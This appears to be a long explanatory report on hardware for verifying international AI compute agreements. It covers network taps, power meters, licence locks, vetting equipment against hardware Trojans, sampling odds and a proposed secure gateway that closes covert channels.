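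Devices that aren't designed as power meters can also measure power. In *Exploiting HDMI and USB Ports for GPU Side-Channel Insights*, Arefin and Serwadda (2024) built a device that plugs into a computer's display or USB port and infers what the GPU is doing from the power at the port. A tap powered by the server beside it might be able to do the same. The draft system overview still leaves open how to power the taps and the analysis computers safely.

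### Cameras and other sensors

Harack and colleagues think a human inspector who walks through a data centre is very unlikely to learn anything highly sensitive with the naked eye. The inspector sees the layout of the building, the machines and the cables, which is what they came to check. A camera that stays for years also records when shifts change, when new racks arrive and which machines the technicians visit most. If a screen or keyboard is in view, it may record passwords too.

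The proposed equipment is not limited to visible-light cameras. Harack and colleagues mention infrared cameras, acoustic detectors, radar and accelerometers, which measure vibration, as ways to notice tampering. They say that such sensors would have "zero effect" on the operator's security if installed correctly. But their report also lists acoustic sensors, accelerometers and electromagnetic monitoring among the possible paths for a security breach, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. A microphone installed to detect someone opening a server can also pick up conversations.

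*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* includes sensors that detect suspicious radio or acoustic signals from the operator's servers, in case the operator is using such signals to smuggle data past the taps. These sensors have to pick up the kind of emissions that spies have used to recover secrets from chips. In the draft, they send the verifier only an alarm, but the operator still has to be confident that they contain no memory or transmitter that could store or send anything else.

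### The analysis computer

The computers in a trusted cluster handle the most sensitive material. A computer that checks a declared computation needs readable data, whereas a tap can hash data without interpreting it. The computer also needs the model's exact weights, because re-execution with slightly different weights gives different results. Checking only a few records limits how much user data reaches the cluster, but the cluster still needs all the weights, because even one re-execution requires the complete model.

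Such a computer is also harder to keep simple. It must run large models, unpack network traffic and accept new checking programs as the rules change, and any of these programs could contain a hidden function. Its official output might be a single "pass" or "fail", but the timing of that answer or a deliberate fault can also carry information. The draft estimates that each fault leaks one bit. Leaking a 256-bit key would therefore take 256 faults, which the operator would surely notice, but a single fault could reveal to the verifier whether a certain military program had appeared in the records.

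The draft's standard for these computers allows practically no leakage to the verifier, but it allows for some cheating by the operator that may go undetected, as long as the operator runs a high risk of being caught. The difference makes sense because the theft of a model can't be undone, while an operator that cheats must keep hiding the cheating.

A compromised analysis computer probably couldn't damage the data centre directly, since it does not need to control production machines. But it could produce a false accusation, and an operator that has kept every rule might then have to reveal more data to clear its name, or face penalties.

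### Devices that could stop the work

A passive splitter has no light source and no way to switch the light off, so it can't inject data into the cable or interrupt the signal on command. Light could still enter the cable from the box behind the splitter, so designers prefer receivers that contain no laser. The splitter also weakens the signal by diverting some of the light to the tap. Engineers at Amodo Design are still studying whether the fastest links in a data centre can tolerate that loss. The operator can test for this reliability problem before it signs anything.

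If an in-path device fails, so does the link. The device can also drop data, which the machines then have to send again, or delay it. When thousands of accelerators train one model together, they regularly wait for each other's results, so a short delay on one link can hold up all of them. The device could also silently corrupt data, which is potentially worse because an operator might spend weeks training a model on slightly wrong numbers. If the machines at both ends attach a cryptographic check to their messages, they will detect any changes, and the device can then only drop or delay data.

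Power meters differ in a similar way. A sensor clipped around a power cable measures the magnetic field without affecting the current, while a meter wired into the cable can cut off the current.

Some proposals include memory wiping, which destroys data by design, to prove that a machine holds no hidden model. The verifier's equipment fills all the machine's memory with random numbers and then requests some of them back at short notice. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* estimates that this takes tens of minutes for the fast memory in a group of servers and hours for their drives. A wipe at the wrong moment, or without the operator's consent, would erase whatever the machines were working on.

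#### Licences and locks

The most powerful verification device is one that can switch chips off. In a licensing scheme, a chip works at full capacity only while it has a valid licence, a digitally signed permit that expires after a set time. Intel already sells processors with features that customers unlock by licence. Under a scheme for AI chips, an operator that broke the rules or refused inspectors would get no new licences, and its chips would slow down or stop.

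The same mechanism lets the verifier deny computing power to an operator that has broken no rules. If licences last 30 days and renewals are spread evenly over the month, half the chips would be idle 15 days after renewals stopped, and all of them after 30. Shorter licences let the verifier punish cheating faster but give an honest operator less time to react. In an online scheme, where chips regularly contact the licensing body, a broken connection could also stop the chips, just as a hostile decision would.

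Harack and colleagues discuss several variants. In one, which they call very hypothetical, each side could cap the other side's hardware at a percentage of its full speed and lower the cap in small steps during a dispute. Other designers have proposed hardware that refuses forbidden computations or destroys itself. Nuclear weapons have a related safeguard, electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use, but the weapon's owner controls those locks.

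Verification could also lock the operator out of its own finished model. The data centre's hardware could encrypt each new model with two keys, one from the operator and one from the verifier, so that neither can use it until the checks are complete and the verifier hands over its key. Harack and colleagues like that this pushes the operator to resolve any doubts quickly. They also acknowledge that if the agreement collapsed before the handover, the operator would presumably never get its model back and would have to train it again. A verifier could also delay a rival's best model for several months by repeatedly reporting inconsistencies.

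Baker and colleagues advise caution with verification tools that also serve as enforcement tools, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Harack and colleagues note that the operator could issue the licences itself while the verifier watched. This would remove the foreign off-switch, but the verifier would then learn of a violation and be unable to stop it.

#### One command, many devices

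AI chips often need maintenance or fail outright, as Harack and colleagues note, so data centre operators keep spares and reroute work. If one in-path device out of a thousand fails, the operator loses a small part of the cluster for an afternoon, but spares are no help if all thousand fail in the same second. The worst case for sabotage is therefore a command that reaches many devices at once, which a hostile state could hold back for years and use at the start of a war.

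Baker and colleagues suggest identical designs, which would make this worse because a single hidden flaw might exist in every data centre on both sides. Each government might then be able to shut down the other's AI, and would have some reason to do it first.

A hidden function could still act after the device's connection to the verifier is removed. It could act on a date fixed in advance. A tap could also receive a signal in an ordinary-looking request, because it reads customers' requests and the verifier's agents can become customers.

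How long the damage lasts depends on how easily the operator can remove the device. Technicians can remove an in-path device and reconnect the cable, which may take hours or days for a large site. They can't remove a lock inside the chip, so the operator would have to replace the chips, at far greater cost.

The damage might extend beyond the data centre. The Hacker News described research into attacks on the electricity grid, in which a computing job alone makes a GPU's power draw swing up and down on a schedule, and the swings show up at the wall socket. A lock that stopped and released tens of thousands of chips together could presumably cause similar swings on a larger scale, though no test of this is known.

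### Finding and hitting the site

A timestamp can help a verifier find a site that its owner wants to hide. Suppose a sensor at the site records a loud bang, and the verifier knows exactly where and when the bang happened. Sound travels about 340 metres per second, so if the sensor records the bang 30 seconds later, the site is somewhere on a circle roughly 10 kilometres from the source. A second bang elsewhere gives another circle, which crosses the first at two points, and a third bang usually shows which point is the site. Harack and colleagues warn of this danger for military assets and say that an electromagnetic pulse would also work. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so using a pulse requires extremely accurate clocks.

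Revealing a large commercial data centre's location poses negligible risk, since satellites have already found it. The risk matters for small military sites and for data centres in shipping containers, which can move. It also matters for chips that regularly prove their location to a foreign server, because the complete record of these checks shows where a country keeps its computing power, including at sites too small for satellites to notice.

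An attacker needs more than the address. A camera may show which building contains the cooling plant, where the power enters and whether there is a backup. Records of power use show when an attack would do the most harm. Information about the electricity supply is also sensitive because the same lines and substations may serve factories or military bases.

### The risk that already exists

AI data centres are already insecure without verifier equipment. Harack and colleagues write that experts believe no civilian AI data centre could withstand a serious attack by a state with strong hacking abilities, and that reaching that level of security will take years of intense effort. IAPS writes that no security standard exists specifically for AI data centres and that their hardware is probably poorly defended against side-channel attacks. Many components come from China, and an attacker could tamper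 with cables, cooling or power systems before installation.

Perrigo's TIME article, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, summarises more alarming claims by Gladstone AI, a consultancy that advises the US government. The consultants had heard of one attack in which someone stole intellectual property from a leading American company's AI data centre, and of another that would have shut a similar site for months if it had worked. They also described a possible attack that would cost as little as $20,000 and could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. The published version of their report leaves out the details, so outsiders can't check these figures. OpenAI said that claims about weaknesses in its security appeared to be outdated.

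The operator should therefore judge how much risk a device adds to what already exists. If a rival can already disable a site easily by attacking its cooling or power equipment, a passive splitter makes sabotage no easier. A licence lock still adds a lot of risk, because it could stop every site at once, remotely. For espionage, a tap on the internet connection of a poorly defended company may give a rival little that it couldn't already steal by hacking, but the same tap in an isolated military data centre might be the only way in.

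This comparison can make verifier equipment look safer than it is. Operators are trying to improve their security, and the devices may stay for many years, so a device that adds little risk today could be the weakest point of a better-protected site in 2030. IAPS recommends that Western countries identify the Chinese components in their AI data centres and buy such components elsewhere. Installing monitoring boxes from Beijing would conflict with that recommendation, although inspectors would examine the boxes far more closely than anyone examines an ordinary pump.

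A hidden function in verifier equipment also carries a risk for the verifier that hacking does not, because everyone knows who supplied the tap, while hackers can hide who they work for. The draft system overview points out that the verifier can practise on identical equipment at home until an attack works. In the real data centre, however, the attack has to stay hidden every time.

Verification might leave the operator better protected. Harack and colleagues argue that every new monitoring device opens another path for attack, but that the scrutiny and money that come with an agreement could make up for it. An operator that checks every cable to satisfy its rival may find a backdoor that someone else put there. This is plausible for commercial sites that have never had such an inspection, but less so for military sites that already do their own inspections.

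## Vetting the equipment before it is installed

A concealed radio, or a shutdown command set for a fixed date, must already be inside the device when it arrives, so the operator can look for it before letting the device into the building. The verifier also has reason to inspect the device, because after even a weekend in the operator's hands it might report whatever the operator wants. Arms control specialists call the operator's check certification, which should establish that the device leaks nothing and does no harm. They call the verifier's check authentication, which should establish that the device reports accurately and that nobody has altered it.

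### Who held it last

A private inspection by one side undermines the other side's inspection, because whoever was last alone with the device could have altered it. Suppose a verifier builds a network tap in its own laboratory and ships it to the data centre. The operator's engineers take it away for a month, open it, X-ray it and return it, saying that they found nothing. The operator is now satisfied, but the verifier can't tell whether the engineers swapped a chip for one that hides forbidden traffic. If the verifier takes the tap back to its laboratory to check, the operator has to inspect it again.

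Inspecting the device together solves only part of the problem. Engineers under observation can't easily swap a chip, but they also can't use methods they want to keep secret from a rival. A very thorough inspection also destroys the chip.

The usual solution is to inspect devices that nobody will install. The two sides make more units than they need and keep them in a store that neither can enter alone. They then draw lots to decide which units go to the operator's laboratory, which go to the verifier's, and which go into the data centre. Units sent to a laboratory never come back, so it doesn't matter what happens to them there, and neither side has been alone with the units that are installed. This works only if neither side can predict or influence the draw. At Karaj, Iranian officials examined a sample camera while IAEA inspectors watched. How much they could infer about the cameras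 that the agency then installed depends on who picked the sample.

### What nuclear inspectors built

The same problem arose in nuclear arms control with radiation detectors. A detector near a warhead can confirm that there is plutonium inside, but the same radiation reveals details of the warhead's design. An information barrier is a box of electronics that takes the full measurement, compares it with agreed limits and switches on a green or a red lamp. The warhead's owner has to be sure that only the lamp's colour gets out, while the inspector has to be sure that the lamp isn't wired to show green whatever the measurement.

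The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such boxes from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative, which was meant to let the agency monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons. The box would check whether plutonium was present, whether its isotopes were in the proportions typical of weapons, and whether there was more than an agreed mass of it. American scientists demonstrated one system to Russian visitors in 2000, and Russian scientists demonstrated another in 2009. The IAEA never used either under an agreement. The host country was expected to supply the equipment, because its security officials would not want foreign electronics near a weapon. That made certification fairly easy, but the inspectors then had to authenticate a box built by the country they were checking.

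Britain and Norway began a joint project in 2007 and designed their information barrier together from the start. In a 2009 exercise they reversed their real positions, with Norway playing the nuclear-armed state and Britain playing the inspectors. A cobalt source stood in for the plutonium. The designers kept the electronics simple and cheap so that the two sides could build many copies and each take some at random to examine at home.

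In 2019, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser, two physicists at Princeton, presented an even simpler information barrier, built around the 6502, a processor from 1975 that powered the Apple II home computer. The 6502 has a few thousand transistors, compared with 80 billion in Nvidia's H100. Nobody in 1975 had a reason to hide a backdoor for warhead inspections in a home computer chip, and hobbyists have since mapped its full circuit.

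None of this has led to a treaty in which inspectors rely on such a box to check real warheads. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* states that three decades of attempts to build electronics that both sides trust have failed for anything more complex than extremely minimal custom chips. It quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

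Joint design and random selection should carry over to AI data centres, but the hardware probably won't. A 6502 processor takes about a million steps per second, which is enough to sort readings from a radiation detector. A 100-gigabit link delivers 100,000 bits in the time of one step, so a tap needs far more capable chips.

### From the design to the rack

Baker and colleagues propose a similar procedure for taps and sensors, but warn that it would be challenging. The common design would be as simple as possible, open for anyone to read and perhaps jointly developed. Publishing the design also attracts outside scrutiny. A specialist they interviewed said that one hardware security laboratory does 90 per cent of its attack testing on open-source hardware, which is easier to study and whose makers are more willing to fix what the testers find.

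Simplicity matters for software as well. The Linux operating system has millions of lines of code, and researchers found more than 1,000 security vulnerabilities in it within a few years. Hypervisors are programs that keep several systems on one computer separate, and some open-source ones have only tens of thousands of lines. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that code meets its specification, may be possible for a program of that size. The proof would not cover the chip that runs the code.

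If one side designed the chip, checking that the finished product matches the design is not enough, because the design itself may contain a backdoor. The other side also has to understand what every part of the design is for. The designer normally holds the key that authorises software updates too, so it could alter every device after the vetting. Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties revoke that key. A tap with fixed logic avoids the problem because nobody can reprogram it, but this also prevents anyone from repairing its flaws.

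For the manufacturing stage, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes placing inspectors and cameras in chip factories and interviewing employees, which it rates as highly feasible within a year. It also suggests that inspectors evaluate the chip designs and check that a few randomly chosen finished chips match them, and says they may have to repeat such tests many times during development.

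When the devices are ready, the operator scans each one for parts that do not belong and takes a random sample apart. Technicians delayer the chips in the sample, grinding or etching away one layer at a time and photographing each with a scanning electron microscope. They check that the pictures match the agreed layout and that the layout produces the agreed circuit. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, but Baker and colleagues point out that technicians can save time by delayering several copies to different depths at once, or by scanning only the part that handles security. Technicians may also have to read the chip's start-up software directly from its memory cells, because malicious software can return a false identity when another program queries it.

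#### Seals and escorts

Seals and tamper-evident enclosures protect the chosen devices on their way to the racks and during their years there by showing when someone has opened an enclosure. For decades the IAEA has used a metal seal about the size of a coin. Technicians record random scratches on the inside of the seal's cap before use, and compare the scratches with the record when an inspector brings the seal back to the agency. An intruder would have to reproduce the scratches to replace the seal unnoticed.

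Seals protect against an intruder whose methods the designer has anticipated, but it is hard to assume this of a rival state. The draft system overview expects no full protection against such an adversary in the near future, if ever. Its design uses seals only as an extra layer and relies on cameras, sensors or guards to watch the equipment.

The verifier's people also have to enter the building to examine the seals. Baker and colleagues point to the long-standing practice in nuclear arms control of having host representatives accompany inspectors at all times. The 1987 treaty that abolished American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles also let the host examine the inspectors' equipment on arrival and impound anything unrelated to the inspection until they left. Escorts can stop an inspector from attaching something to a server, but UNSCOM's experience with its translators suggests that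 they can't stop one of their own colleagues from taking a bribe. The draft overview would let the operator insist on inspection teams whose members have diverse backgrounds and watch one another.

### The odds of finding an altered device

Suppose the two sides make 100 taps, the verifier secretly alters 10 of them, and the operator takes apart 10 drawn by lot. The chance that the first tap is clean is 90 in 100. If it is, the chance that the second is clean is 89 in 99, and so on. Multiplying the ten fractions gives about a 33 per cent chance that all ten are clean, so the operator has about a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one altered tap. If the verifier altered only one tap, the chance of finding it is 10 per cent.

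| Altered taps among 100 | Chance of finding one with 10 teardowns | With 25 teardowns | With 50 teardowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| 5 | 42% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 67% | 95% | over 99.9% |

To be able to halt a whole data centre, a verifier has to alter many devices, so tearing down a random sample will probably expose the tampering. Spying may require only one altered device, and the operator would have to destroy 95 out of 100 taps to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

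Larger orders do not need proportionally larger samples. If 100 taps out of 10,000 are altered, opening 300 gives about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. That is 3 per cent of the order, compared with 25 per cent for the same confidence in the smaller batch, where a tenth of the taps were altered. But if only one tap in the 10,000 were altered, opening 300 would give just a 3 per cent chance of finding it.

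The operator can also reduce the risk from a single spying tap by assigning taps to cables at random. If only one cable carries the secret the verifier wants, a single altered tap among 100 has a 1 per cent chance of ending up there. To get an even chance, the verifier would have to alter 50 taps, and the operator would then almost certainly find one by tearing down ten. Random placement helps much less when the secret passes through many cables, as an encryption key might.

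The verifier also takes a sample, to check for tampering by the operator, and faces the same odds of missing it. An operator that wants to smuggle out the results of secret work may need only one blind tap on the right cable.

All these figures assume that whoever opens an altered tap recognises the alteration. If the technicians recognise it only half the time, the 67 per cent in the first example drops to about 41 per cent. If the alteration is in the shared design, every tap has it, and opening more of them is useless unless somebody knows what to look for.

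### Changes that a teardown can miss

A malicious change to a chip is called a hardware Trojan. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) defines it as a change or addition that adds or removes a function, or makes the chip less reliable. The researchers made their own by changing the type of dopant in transistors already in the design, without adding anything or altering the wiring. Dopants are traces of other elements that manufacturers mix into silicon to make it conduct. According to Threatpost's *Researchers Develop Undetectable Hardware Trojans*, the team said that the altered circuit resists close optical inspection and comparison with a "golden chip", a specimen known to be good.

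They tested it on designs including the random number generator in a generation of Intel processors. A generator weakened this way can produce keys that look random but that an attacker can guess. In a tap, such a flaw could let a stranger forge the device's signature, although nobody had added a radio, a wire or even a transistor.

Calling differences in doping "undetectable" goes too far. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) note in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that special methods can make them visible under an electron microscope, though they expect that getting good images of a whole chip this way would be costly and difficult.

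Dorschel and colleagues' own experiments concern a simpler trick, which is to swap parts of a chip that look alike. Engineers assemble chips from standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each perform one logical operation. The researchers compared cells in electron microscope pictures of four chips from successive manufacturing generations. In every generation they found pairs of cells that do different things but look the same, or almost the same. Typically one cell gives the opposite output to the other. For example, one passes a signal on unchanged, while the other turns every 0 into a 1 and every 1 into a 0. Swapping them reverses a decision inside the chip. The researchers used such swaps to put a backdoor into the design of a small open-source processor. The backdoor gave an ordinary program privileges it should not have had, and inspectors could not have seen it in pictures of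 this quality.

This result is less discouraging for verifier equipment than it sounds, because designers can find the lookalike pairs in advance and leave them out of a high-security chip. Dorschel and colleagues expect this to make the chip only slightly larger or slower. The chip generation with the smallest features had markedly more lookalikes than the others they studied, which supports the idea of making monitoring devices on older production lines. But they assumed an honest design and an attacker who only swaps cells. They write that no practical defence exists against a factory that is free to do anything. A rival state that makes the chips for its own taps might have that freedom.

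Even a perfect teardown destroys the chips it examines, and nobody has a practical, equally detailed way to check the chip that will be installed. Dorschel and colleagues report that the non-destructive methods either need a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays, or produce images that are too coarse. A state could presumably get synchrotron time for a few suspicious chips, but not for every tap in a data centre.

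Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, surveyed the available checks on chip design and production and concluded that no single technique is sufficient. They recommend combining several checks and reserving the strictest for the chips whose failure would do the most harm. They also want neutral third parties to do the verifying, so that manufacturers would not have to reveal confidential information to competitors. Cankaya and colleagues highlight another attack from the survey, in which someone replaces the piece of silicon inside an otherwise genuine package. A later update cannot repair this kind of tampering or a change to the silicon's doping.

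Governments have trouble vetting even the chips they buy for themselves. In August 2026 the US National Security Agency published guidance on deliberate threats to custom chips, according to Rambus, a company that sells chip security technology. The guidance covers the first of three planned levels of assurance. In the extended version of their paper, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014) wrote that nobody had yet reported a hardware Trojan in practice. The lack of reports is only mildly reassuring, because hardware Trojans are designed to escape notice.

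### Build a trusted chip, or do without one

Some researchers want to build a chip that rivals can all trust. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), written for the British research agency ARIA, describes a "guarantee processor" that sits in the same device as the AI chip and would make verifiable claims about what the AI chip has done and will do. Aarne and Petrie see the most distinctive advantages of this design, known as FlexHEG, in international governance.

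A processor so close to the AI chip could observe much more than a tap at the edge of the building. A claim about future behaviour could also be worth more than a record of the past, because a verifier can't prevent a forbidden training run that it learns about afterwards. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, a proposal from an American think tank, adds the commercial argument that hardware that can prove how someone is using it would let companies export AI chips more widely and protect their own models. It calls for a publicly backed, open research programme, so the cost would not fall on arms control alone.

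The draft system overview takes the opposite view and recommends that researchers give very low priority to processors that two rival states would both trust. Hardening a supply chain takes years even if it only has to satisfy one country's security agencies. A trusted processor would also depend on other chips. In a tap, for example, a signal processor must first turn pulses of light into bits, and if that chip is compromised, the trusted processor behind it works with false data. Cankaya and colleagues avoid the problem with a design in which each side runs its own processor and both sides can check the output, as the next section describes.

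Without a shared chip, both sides still have to inspect the splitters, cables and enclosures, and each needs at least one processor that it trusts. But technicians can inspect fused glass much more easily than a chip with billions of transistors. The draft overview also suggests making these parts easy to swap, so that either side can remove one at short notice and send it to a laboratory.

For an agreement in the next few years, the case against shared chips looks stronger than the case for them. Decades of nuclear work produced very little shared electronics, even though the chips involved were far simpler. That could change over a longer period. Baker and colleagues expect that devices outside the AI chip will always leave sizeable margins of error, which matters more as developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing. If a few hundred chips are eventually enough for a serious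 violation, a verifier may need something like FlexHEG.

### What vetting costs the verifier

A device that is simple enough to vet usually gives the verifier less information. The simplest tap in the draft overview hashes traffic in arbitrary slices, without detecting where one file ends and the next begins. This keeps its logic small enough to check, but the verifier can't ask for a particular file. The verifier must instead challenge a stretch of traffic long enough to contain whole files, or rely on labels that the operator has supplied.

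The tap's position also matters. Baker and colleagues estimate that a tap between individual AI chips would have to handle terabytes per second, and that builders would have to modify proprietary parts in the same package as the chip. Traffic between servers or racks is roughly a tenth of that and the equipment is more modular, so a tap there is easier to build and presumably to vet. But it misses what the chips inside one server exchange with each other, so Baker and colleagues suggest it may serve better as a supplement to re-execution than as proof by itself.

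Openness also creates a risk, because an operator that knows every detail of a device can build a copy and practise defeating it in private. The attribute checks for warheads had a similar weakness. Everyone involved knew the limits, and a lump of plutonium with the right isotopes and enough mass would turn the lamp green whether or not it came from a weapon. Harack and colleagues list "transparent infrastructure; secret test content" among their best practices, which suggests a partial remedy. The verifier can publish the design of a tap but keep secret which records it will challenge and when.

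Keeping the tests secret can't hide the equipment's physical limits from the operator. Suppose both sides have approved a simple power meter with an error of 2 per cent. On a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, the operator knows that it can run secret work on about 2,000 of them without pushing the reading outside the margin. A secret job on 10,000 would stand out, but with one on 1,000 the meter is hardly more likely to raise an alarm than with none at all. A more precise meter would detect smaller jobs, but it would also leak more information about the operator's workloads through the power side channel.

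## Limiting what installed equipment can send out

Vetting makes it less likely that a malicious device gets into the building, but a spy may need only one. The operator can therefore treat every processor from the verifier as hostile and control every path by which information could leave it, since a secret captured by a tap is useless to the verifier until it gets out. The verifier wants similar control over the operator's outgoing traffic, which might hide the results of a secret computation.

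Cankaya and colleagues' Secure Gateway Device (2026) is the most detailed design that tries to satisfy both sides. It builds on Harack and colleagues' "digital perimeter", in which equipment at the edge of a cluster commits the operator to a record of everything that passes through.

### A packet's route through the device

All traffic between the accelerators and the outside world must pass through the device, which ideally sits just behind the point where the data centre decrypts internet traffic. At a large site, the designers expect to spread the work over many smaller units.

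Data travels in packets, each with a payload, such as a piece of a model's answer, and headers with the addresses and numbers that the network needs to deliver it. When a packet reaches the device, an active warden overwrites the header fields that the sender could choose freely and holds the packet until a fixed release time. The name comes from the warden who reads the prisoners' letters in Simmons's example. A hash processor then computes one hash over the payloads of a group of packets. The packets continue to the customer, and the hash goes to the verifier over a dedicated optical fibre.

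The headers need cleaning because even a harmless-looking number can carry a message. A customer's computer can choose the port number for each connection. An accomplice who picks port 5000 to mean 0 and port 5001 to mean 1 sends one hidden bit per connection, or about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 connections a second. When the data centre opens the connection itself, it can typically choose from about 28,000 port numbers, so each choice can carry almost 15 hidden bits. The warden replaces the chosen port with a random one and keeps a table of the replacements so that replies still reach the right program.

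### Random numbers from a joint coin flip

The warden would be easiest to check if it filled every free field with zeros, as it does with the padding at the end of short packets. But other fields have to be unpredictable. For example, an attacker can hijack a connection by guessing its sequence numbers. The warden therefore needs random numbers, and whoever supplied them could hide messages in them, much as the missile sensor could have hidden a silo number in its signatures.

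Cankaya and colleagues solve this with a coin flip between two devices, one from each side. Each device picks a number and sends the other a hash of it, which commits it to that number. Once both have sent their hashes, the devices reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit, writing 0 where the two bits agree and 1 where they differ. If the operator's number is 0110 and the verifier's is 1011, the result is 1101. Real numbers have to be much longer, because anyone could guess a four-bit number from its hash. The result is random as long as at least one side chose its number at random, so neither side needs to trust the other's device. A side that dislikes the result could refuse to reveal its number, but the other side would notice.

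The two devices prepare these numbers in bulk so that no packet has to wait for one. The warden must use them in order, since otherwise it could send a message by choosing which ones to use. Both sides receive a copy of the cleaned traffic and can check that each header contains the expected number.

### Recomputing every hash

The verifier supplies the hash processor because the verifier must be sure that the hashes are genuine. The processor handles readable customer data, so the operator needs to know that the processor sends out only hashes. An optical splitter on the outgoing fibre gives the operator a copy of every bit that leaves. The operator has the traffic and knows the agreed hash function, so it computes the same hashes on its own hardware and compares them with the copied output.

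This check is much stronger than the one the Americans could have made on their silo sensors. A sensor message could have many valid signatures, but a given piece of data has only one correct hash, so a processor that changes even one bit to hide a message produces a visible mismatch. The parties could lose this advantage if the taps also sign their hashes to prove where they came from, as they do in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*. To keep Simmons's channel closed, the parties would have to use one of the existing signature schemes that allow only one valid signature per message.

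Comparing the hashes reveals a theft but may not prevent it. A hash is 256 bits long, the same length as many encryption keys, so a single false hash could leak an entire key before the operator noticed. To prevent this, the operator could hold back each hash until its own computation has confirmed it. This would also let the operator suppress hashes, although the verifier would notice they were missing.

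### Sending the signal again

A dishonest processor could also send the correct hashes and hide its message in the exact timing of the light pulses, or in slight changes of wavelength. The operator therefore puts its own re-timer on the fibre. The re-timer turns the light into an electrical signal and sends the same bits onward with its own laser and timing, so the original wavelengths and delays never reach the verifier.

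The operator's re-timer could alter the hashes, so a second splitter, placed after it, sends a copy of its output back to the verifier's hash processor, which compares the copy with what it sent. The hashes therefore travel from the hash processor through a splitter for the operator, the re-timer, and a splitter for the verifier before reaching the verifier.

The warden delays customer traffic for a similar reason, but here the suspect is the operator. Suppose the warden collects packets in 10-millisecond windows and releases each window's packets together. On a 100-gigabit link, a window can hold up to 625,000 small packets, so an operator can still signal about 19 bits per window, or 1,900 bits per second, by choosing how many to send. It can send far more by choosing the order of packets from different connections. Cankaya and colleagues suggest fixing both the number of packets per connection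 and their order, which would leave the operator little to signal with except the times at which connections open and close. Customers should hardly notice the delay, since a model typically takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to produce each token (a word or word fragment).

### Who has to trust what

| Part | Who relies on it | How the other side checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Hash processor | Verifier | The operator recomputes every hash |
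| Re-timer on the hash fibre | Operator | The verifier compares what went in with what came out |
| Number generators for the coin flip | Each side relies on its own | Each side's number makes the result random |
| Active warden | Neither side has to take it on trust | Both compare the cleaned headers with the agreed numbers |
| Splitters and one-way optical parts | Both | Both inspect them |

No processor in this table needs to be trusted by both sides, which is the design's main attraction after decades of failed attempts to build shared electronics. Both sides do have to trust the optical splitters, but the simplest ones contain no logic, and the draft system overview suggests checking them under a microscope. Both sides also have to trust that the building has no hidden radio or extra cable, since either would bypass all of these comparisons.

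### How much the hash fibre could carry

Cankaya and colleagues do not specify how much data each hash should cover. Suppose the parties agree on one hash per megabyte. A full 100-gigabit link carries 12,500 megabytes per second, so the hash processor sends 12,500 hashes of 256 bits, or 3.2 million bits per second. This is 1/31,250 of the traffic. But if nobody recomputed the hashes, the processor could send stolen data in their place and leak 1 terabyte of model weights in about 29 days.

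| Data behind each hash | Permitted output on a full 100-gigabit link | Time to carry out 1 terabyte if nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| One small packet (200 bytes) | 16 Gbit/s | 8 minutes |
| 1 megabyte | 3.2 Mbit/s | 29 days |
| 1 gigabyte | 3.2 kbit/s | 79 years |

Covering more data with each hash protects the weights, but recomputation is still needed because a single false hash is long enough to leak a key. Larger hashed blocks also make checking more laborious, since a verifier who wants to examine one short answer must have the operator reproduce the whole gigabyte hashed with it. If a single hash covered a month of traffic, checking it would mean repeating a month of computation.

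If each hash covers very little data, the verifier may be able to work out what the data was. A model that streams its answer to a customer often sends each token in its own packet. A typical model has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, so if each hash covers one packet and the rest of the packet is predictable, the verifier can hash all 200,000 possibilities in advance and look up every token of the answer. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a chip as fast as those used for Bitcoin mining could try every sequence of three tokens within a month, or sequences of almost seven if it tried only the thousand most likely continuations at each step. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each packet or hashing about a hundred packets together. Their assumptions deliberately favour the attacker, who might also have to guess timestamps and other details in the packet.

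### What anyone has built

The Secure Gateway Device is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues tested the idea only in their slow software simulation, and they say it needs empirical validation and needs security specialists to try attacking it.

Most of the parts already exist in other industries. The German stock exchange uses dozens of commercial tapping devices to record and timestamp trading traffic, and regulators may later use these records as evidence against traders. The devices contain field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture. An FPGA is harder to sabotage in the factory because the attacker doesn't know what circuit it will contain. By the designers' estimate, hashing 400 gigabits per second would take up about 13 per cent of a $4,000 FPGA. The warden is less mature. According to the draft system overview, the most advanced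 one is a reprogrammed network switch built by researchers at Rice University, and nobody has yet built one on an FPGA.

The equipment for the outer links looks cheap. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that the materials would cost $885,000 for a data centre with 200,000 GPUs, even if the traffic were 100 times what he expects from customers' requests and answers. That is about 0.01 per cent of the $9.3 billion that xAI's first Colossus data centre is thought to have cost. The estimate leaves out installation, guards and inspections, and nobody has published measurements of the traffic that crosses the edge of such a site. Cankaya also wrote the draft system overview and led the work on the gateway, so agreement among these three sources is not independent confirmation.

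In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, written in the summer of 2026, the hardware engineering firm Amodo says it is creating a pilot that combines network taps with re-execution on a rack of Nvidia H200 GPUs. It also describes a testbed at the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded red team, which tries to defeat the equipment, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including the failures. Amodo does not describe either project as a test of a complete Secure Gateway Device.

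Much work seems to remain. *Fides*, an open-source software testbed for verification methods, summarises a progress report by Amodo that graded new types of tap as "not started" and wardens against side channels as "not on track". The summary is a rough guide at best, because it gives the total number of tasks as 17 but its grades add up to 18.

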